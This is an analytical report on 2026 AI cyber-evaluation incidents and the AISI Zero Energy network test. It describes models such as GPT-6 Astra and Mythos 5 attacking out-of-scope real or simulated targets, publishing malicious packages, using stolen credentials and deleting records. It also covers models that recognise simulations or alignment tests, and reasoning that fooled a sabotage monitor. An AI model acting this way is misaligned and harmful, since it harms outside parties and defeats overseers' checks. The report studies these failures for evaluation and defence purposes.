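| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column comes from the models' written reasoning and is only a rough guide. It still makes GPT-5.5's zero less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more skilled model that reasoned the same way might have attacked. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

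The margins of error are wider than the number of runs suggests, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Astra's 500 runs in September included five per scenario. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, they are equivalent to about 167 independent runs. The margin of error around 29% would then be about seven percentage points either way instead of four, which is still far too small to explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

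A language model wrote the scenarios with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and every scenario was a difficult hacking task, so the 29% is not a forecast of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. The figures are more useful for comparing models.

### How the instructions changed Astra's behaviour

Souly and colleagues also tested whether unclear limits explained Astra's attacks. They took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the line and in 4 of 49 runs with it.

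One sentence removed most of the behaviour, as the "DO NOT ATTACK" section did for Mythos 5. This supports the view that AISI's July instructions were an important cause. But the original instructions already named what was in scope, and a person doing a security test would normally understand that a stranger's project was out of scope. Astra often discussed the scope in its reasoning and sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. Among other justifications, it reasoned that its code was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack, or that no other route was left.

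The software that ran the test probably also raised the attack rate. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. There was no operator, so the software always sent the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human operator could have refused, which might have prevented some of those attacks.

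The automatic reply is standard in AISI's tests and many others. It makes sense when a tester wants an agent to keep working, but in a test of behaviour it can look like approval when a model asks for permission. This doesn't entirely excuse Astra, which sometimes went ahead after writing that the message was automated and often attacked without asking anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

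### When a model recognises the simulation

Simulation lets testers study attacks without endangering anyone, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently than it would on the real internet. It may attack more freely if it expects no real harm, or behave better than usual if it suspects that its alignment is being tested.

The first problem applies to Astra, which wrote in 89% of the October runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Souly and colleagues had tried to make the simulation convincing by giving the imitating model tools for calculations it tended to get wrong and letting it correct mistakes that Astra had noticed. They accept that recognising the simulation may have caused some of Astra's attacks.

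A short calculation shows how little the overall rate reveals in such a case. If *s* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the simulation, *a* its attack rate in those runs and *b* its attack rate in the others, then

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

For Astra, *s* is 0.89 and the overall rate is 32%. As *b* rises from zero to 100%, *a* falls from 36% to 24%. The overall rate is therefore compatible with any value of *b*, the rate that matters most for predicting what Astra would do on the real internet. Testers can look at the remaining runs separately, but there are only about 33, and a model may recognise a simulation without writing that it has.

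Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Their training may have improved their behaviour, or they may have become better at noticing this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Mythos 5's 60% attack rate is easier to interpret, because the model rarely showed either kind of awareness.

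Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The institute also published work on how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against users' intentions.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Their main reason is that models also write this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of a model on real work. The argument is convincing for Mythos 5 but less certain for Astra, whose statements were correct in these tests. Astra might attack only simulated targets if it could reliably tell a simulation from the real internet, but nobody has shown that it can.

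### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's own four incidents are a useful comparison with AISI's because the set-up was different. They all happened in hacking tests built by one outside firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake. A model that reached a working website therefore had some reason to think the site was an imitation. At AISI, the testers had switched internet access on deliberately.

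In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents. It had disclosed three in July and found a fourth in August, after its first search had missed some transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used stolen credentials | Simulated |
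| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Simulated, until it realised they were real and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation, as they had regularly written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and reckless in pursuing their task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed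 based only on what the model had written.

Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had several times responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or not. Because the model was prepared to attack either way, a false belief that the system wasn't real can't fully explain what it did. But that belief probably played some part, since unambiguous evidence did stop the model.

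Anthropic also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

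Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes. AISI's work on cheating had shown that models leave much out of it, and some of what they write may justify what they were already doing. The reasoning can also mislead safety systems that read it. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to detect sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

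The other two models Anthropic analysed in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays with hints that it lacked authorization, so unclear permission seems to explain much of what it did. In the incident, the internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck, which is a reason not to judge a model's character from a single run.

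Mythos 5 performed worst in both Anthropic's and AISI's simulations, but the measured rates depend heavily on the design of the test. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The tests used different situations and measures, so neither pair of figures is a general rate of misbehaviour. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

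The cause within the model is still unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, whether or not they were true, but they lacked the training information to check. Anthropic, which had access to its own training records, found no single cause. It saw biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

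### METR's independent review

As far as is known, METR had not published its review of the AISI incident by mid-November. In October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Their agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR interview employees and see confidential information.

An outside review would be valuable because AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model, so each could benefit from blaming the other's work. Both have admitted faults of their own, which makes their accounts more credible. But they shared findings during the October investigation, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run its simulations and classify the results. METR could check those classifications against the original transcripts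 and compare July's runs with and without the wrong prompt.

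## Testing after the incident: the Zero Energy network

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it could resume most testing, and two months later it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. The agents in that test had no internet connection, and AISI monitored them. But a mistake in the set-up again affected the result, this time by giving the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

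### Three changes and their cost in realism

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. AISI calls this work the first phase and says more remains. All three changes make testing safer, but each can also make a test less like a real attack.

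The controls on internet access probably reduce realism the most, because an agent without a connection may fail for lack of a tool that a human attacker would download. They can also exaggerate the gap between models, since a model that can write its own tools may manage without downloads while a weaker one depends on them. Testers could check for these effects by running the same range twice, once with the standard tools and once with a large library of tools and manuals stored on the test machine. If the success rate barely changed, the missing connection would probably not explain the failures.

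Live monitoring makes a test less realistic when it interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong. July's runs had about 1,745 messages each. If a monitor wrongly stopped one message in 10,000, it would end about 16% of such runs early, and at one in 1,000, about 83%. A tester who counted those runs as failures would badly underestimate the agent's abilities. Staff can avoid this by reviewing each alarm and letting harmless runs continue, but someone must then be available day and night for runs that last more than a day.

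This drawback seems acceptable, since nobody fully watched the agents in real time in any of the summer's three incidents. Martin, the former NCSC head, called AISI's account of its lessons "commendably specific".

Clear limits make a capability test safer and unsanctioned actions easier to interpret, but a test with careful instructions reveals little about how agents behave under the vague ones people often give them. In AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence about scope removed most of the unsanctioned actions. Limits can also lower a capability score below what the agent could achieve for a criminal, who would not forbid it to trick an employee or attack a supplier. Testers can study both problems in simulations where the agent cannot reach real people, although the model may recognise the simulation.

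### American guidance on incidents in training and testing

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover cases in which an agent undermines its operator's rules or safeguards without being told to. They are grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the incident is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

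AISI's handling of the July incident would have done well on most of these, but badly on detection, which took about three days.

CAISSI developed the practices with the NSA and CISA, drawing on standard guidance for computer security incidents and its own experience testing frontier models. CAISSI was still publishing general guidance almost three months after its last known assessment of a particular model. The practices are voluntary, so a developer can adopt the technical steps but choose not to tell the government about an incident.

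### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones had no defenders, so AISI planned harder ranges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, these would include endpoint detection (software on each computer that looks for signs of an attack) and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, but nobody responds to incidents.

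The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which quotes AISI's technical report, describes three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. An attacker who controls the corporate forest therefore does not automatically control the research one. The network also has single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for its most powerful administrator accounts, and it signs or encrypts internal traffic.

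AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the US security company SpecterOps. In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders had planted a chain of weaknesses that led to the goal, but this time they deliberately planted no such route. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

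The lack of a planted route makes the test more realistic, because nobody arranges a real company's mistakes into a usable order. It also makes failures harder to interpret. Without a fixed list of steps, testers can't credit an agent with completing 16 of 32, and until an agent succeeded, nobody could be sure that success was possible.

It also conflicts with AISI's promise after July to check that agents could solve its tasks by the intended route, since Zero Energy had no such route. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI instead ran the test offline and separately monitored the agents to keep them within its limits. These precautions were sensible, particularly since GPT-6 Astra had often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations. They would have made it much harder for an agent that gave up on the permitted task in November to reach a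 stranger's project.

Each agent started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent had a connection to the simulated network but no username or password. AISI told each agent to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and gave no hints. To prove it had succeeded, the agent had to submit the built-in administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

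A hash is too long to guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent got it from the network, but it doesn't show how. The agents also couldn't have looked up a solution, because the range was new and they were offline. This is an advantage over public benchmarks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but was concerned that the model might have encountered the material before, so it built another set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities.

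### Every completed run by two models, and none by a third

The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models, with 95% intervals from the Wilson formula used for The Last Ones.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
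| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Number of runs not known | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's token or time limit per run is not known, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are hard to interpret. Sol may have been stuck, or it may have been making slow progress when it reached the limit.

The token budget could matter a great deal. If the two Astra models cost about the same per token, GPT-6 Astra's cost implies that its median run used about 187 million tokens. A cap of 100 million, as on The Last Ones, would then have turned most of its successes into failures. The two models would have seemed very different in ability, although on this network they differed mainly in how much time and money they needed.

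In its fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Several headlines gave the time as five hours, but the median run took almost three times as long. The fastest time still matters to defenders because an attack that takes five hours could start and finish overnight.

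Long runs are also a problem for testers. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, and must have done some of its 12 runs at the same time to fit them into four days. Half of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs took at least 42.6 hours, so a tester with a few days' access to a similar model would have little time to find a fault, correct it and start again.

### What 12 out of 12 can show

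A perfect score doesn't mean that the model always succeeds. When every run is a success, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to

n / (n + z²),

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 12 runs, this is 12 / 15.84, or about 76%. A model with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 3% of the time, and a model with a rate of 90% would do so about 28% of the time.

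AISI would need 73 successes in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%. At $168 each, these runs would cost about $12,000, so time and computing capacity would probably be larger obstacles than money. Most purposes don't require the extra precision, because an attacker who succeeds three times out of four is already a serious threat. If retrying is cheap, that attacker can do almost as well as one who always succeeds.

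Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem had nothing to do with the agent. But an interruption is more likely to hit a slow run than a fast one, so dropping unfinished runs can make a model look slightly faster and more reliable than it is. If AISI had counted the run as a failure, the score would have been 11 of 12, with an interval from 65% to 99%. Even that stricter count leaves little doubt that GPT-6 Astra could usually take over this network.

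The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is also unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose Sol had only two runs. If the models were equally good and two of their 14 combined runs failed, both failures would be Sol's only about 1% of the time. Chance would be even less likely if Sol made more attempts.

As with The Last Ones, the intervals cover only chance variation on one network, and here every run also shared the same faults.

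### Faults and limits, by direction

AISI discusses caveats at length in its report. Some conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company would be, while others may have hindered the agents.

| Condition | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Router misconfiguration | Easier | Agents could reach internal servers sooner than intended |
| No security team | Easier | Nobody investigated or responded to an alarm |
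| Some Windows protections off | Easier | These included Credential Guard, which protects stored login details |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Easier | The systems lacked later security fixes |
| OpenAI's safeguards off | Easier than for a member of the public | The released version has stricter limits |
| No human help | May understate ability | A skilled person could correct an agent's mistakes |
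| Scaffold open to improvement | May understate ability | Better tools might save time or open other routes |
| Limited budget | May understate ability | More tokens might help with harder goals |
| No internet access | May understate ability | Agents could not download tools or read manuals |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Either | There was less to search, but also less neglect to exploit |

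These conditions don't cancel out, and nobody can work out their combined effect without knowing how much each one mattered. Whether a condition is a caveat also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The disabled safeguards, for example, are a caveat only for conclusions about what an ordinary subscriber could do with the models.

The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the conditions that may understate ability couldn't have lowered their success rates. A better scaffold or a larger budget might make them faster or help them against a harder network, and might also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the Astra models' success rates can't go any higher, Zero Energy in its present form can no longer separate the best models by success rate, only by time and cost. AISI had expected The Last Ones to reach this point as models improved. Zero Energy, its replacement, reached the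 same point soon after AISI began using it.

The missing Windows protections are a test artefact. AISI turned them off because they did not work well with nested virtualization, in which one simulated computer runs inside another, and a real company wouldn't have that problem. The old patches are more realistic, because many companies probably install updates later than they should.

Losing internet access apparently hurt the Astra models' performance little. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. On this network at least, the best agents managed without downloads, which were the reason AISI had allowed open internet access in July. The lack of access might have contributed more to Sol's failures, though there is no direct evidence of this.

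### How much did the router fault help?

AISI meant the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and take over the outward-facing machines before getting further in. A misconfigured router let them skip this stage and reach protected internal servers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had not caught the mistake.

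Security testers sometimes choose a starting position like this deliberately, in what they call an "assumed compromise" test, which assumes an attacker has already got in and examines what happens next. AISI acknowledges that Zero Energy became such a test by accident. The results are therefore evidence that the Astra models can take over the research systems once they can reach the internal network, and weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

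AISI is not known to have measured how much the fault helped the models. The most direct way would be to repair the router and test the same models again with the same budget. If GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in only six of 12 runs, that would be strong evidence that the fault had helped, because a drop that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If it succeeded in nine of 12, the drop could easily be due to chance, which would produce one that large about 22% of the time, and AISI would need more runs to tell whether the fault had helped.

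The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between its parts and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two would show how much harder the whole attack is than the part that starts inside. AISI would have to include the two Astra models to learn how much the fault affected the December result. If it tested only newer models, any improvement in ability could hide the effect of a harder start.

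The fault matters less when comparing models. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same faulty network, it had the same advantage and still failed, so the gap between Sol and the Astra models would reflect a real difference in ability. But the result wouldn't show what that difference is. Sol might never have noticed that it could reach the internal servers, or it might have reached them and made no further progress.

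The misconfigured router removed a whole stage of the attack, so a company that has configured its router correctly can't tell from the result how long its outer defences would hold. The fault arguably made the test more realistic in one way, since real networks have misconfigured routers too and nobody at AISI had planted this one. With no planted route, every success had to depend on weaknesses that the builders had overlooked or accepted. An agent that finds and uses an accidental weakness has shown a skill that real attackers need.

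### An attack that nobody tried to stop

Mathur calls Zero Energy a "weakly defended" network, while AISI calls it hardened. Both are partly right, because the network had strong technical protections but nobody to notice and respond to an attack. In the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the agent and disconnect the affected machines. With GPT-6 Astra, it would have had almost two days.

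Whether a team would have noticed is a separate question, and one that Zero Energy did not test. The best available evidence comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short hacking challenges:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
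| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was better at attacking than Sol, but almost no better at avoiding detection. If this pattern holds on larger networks, the gap between the two models on Zero Energy overstates how much more dangerous Astra would be to a company with an alert security team. They were only six percentage points apart at attacking simulated networks in Irregular's challenges, yet Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy and Sol never did. Small differences in short tasks can add up over a long attack, and short challenges leave little room for a strong model to do better.

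Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This seems to contradict AISI's result, most likely because the two organisations tested different things. Zero Energy was hardened in many ways, but some of its protections were off, its patches were old and its router was misconfigured, so it was probably not fully hardened in Irregular's sense. The organisations' budgets and scaffolds may also have differed. Until somebody runs the same model on both sets of targets, "hardened" is too loose a term to support a general claim about which networks are safe.

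### How AISI, OpenAI and the NCSC read the result

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was one of the models that did. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and models' hacking abilities had still improved faster than it predicted. That should make governments cautious about any plan that depends on models not gaining a particular ability for another year.

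AISI treats the results as a minimum. Because of the new behaviour it saw, it thinks the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This is reasonable about their general skill, since the agents had no human help and a better set-up might get more out of them. But the results are a minimum only for networks like the one AISI tested, including its router fault. AISI has not shown that either model can take over a network with a working router.

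AISI had not seen agents do this kind of research in any earlier range, and takes it as a sign that they have become better at solving problems on their own. But earlier ranges had a planted route, so agents had less need to invent anything, and part of the change may come from the new test. Sol's failure on Zero Energy is better evidence that the models have improved, because older and newer models were tested on the same task.

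OpenAI did not comment on the results, according to Diario TI. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's statement that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate verification to access its cybersecurity functions. That is a reason to doubt that a subscriber could repeat the test for $168. But AISI did not test how well those limits hold, so the Zero Energy results provide no evidence for or against them.

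The result also bears on OpenAI's own risk rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous abilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

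OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical, and AISI thinks its findings support that rating. The Zero Energy test fits the second definition of Critical fairly well, because the agents received only a goal and worked out how to reach it. However, that definition requires an "end-to-end" attack, and the router fault let the agents skip the first stage. The test is weaker evidence on the first definition, which concerns real systems, because the company was simulated.

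The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. He warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. The NCSC bases this judgement on the security practices it commonly encounters, and thinks Zero Energy was probably better protected than many real networks.

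AISI's result alone does not fully support this claim, because no agent in the test attacked a real company, but the claim is still plausible. A poorly maintained network may offer several routes easier than the one the agents found, and may have no more people monitoring it than Zero Energy did. The claim also concerns only some networks, so a few well-defended companies would not disprove it.

The NCSC advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also told them to remove unnecessary internet connections, install urgent patches within hours, and monitor their systems continuously. Haigh said none of the advice was new, only more urgent. It would be good advice even if the router fault explained much of the result, because the same measures work against human attackers. Martin made a similar point about priorities after the summer's incidents, noting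 that the Iranian state had apparently come very close to disrupting water supplies in parts of the United States in an attack that had nothing to do with AI.

Haigh also expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. He estimated that they trail the best closed models by four to six months, while AISI estimated four to seven. Applied to GPT-6 Astra's release in September, AISI's range gives a date between January and April. But AISI had warned that the lag might not hold after a jump in capability, and the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like such a jump. Haigh's forecast of some time in 2027 is therefore safer than a date calculated from the lag.
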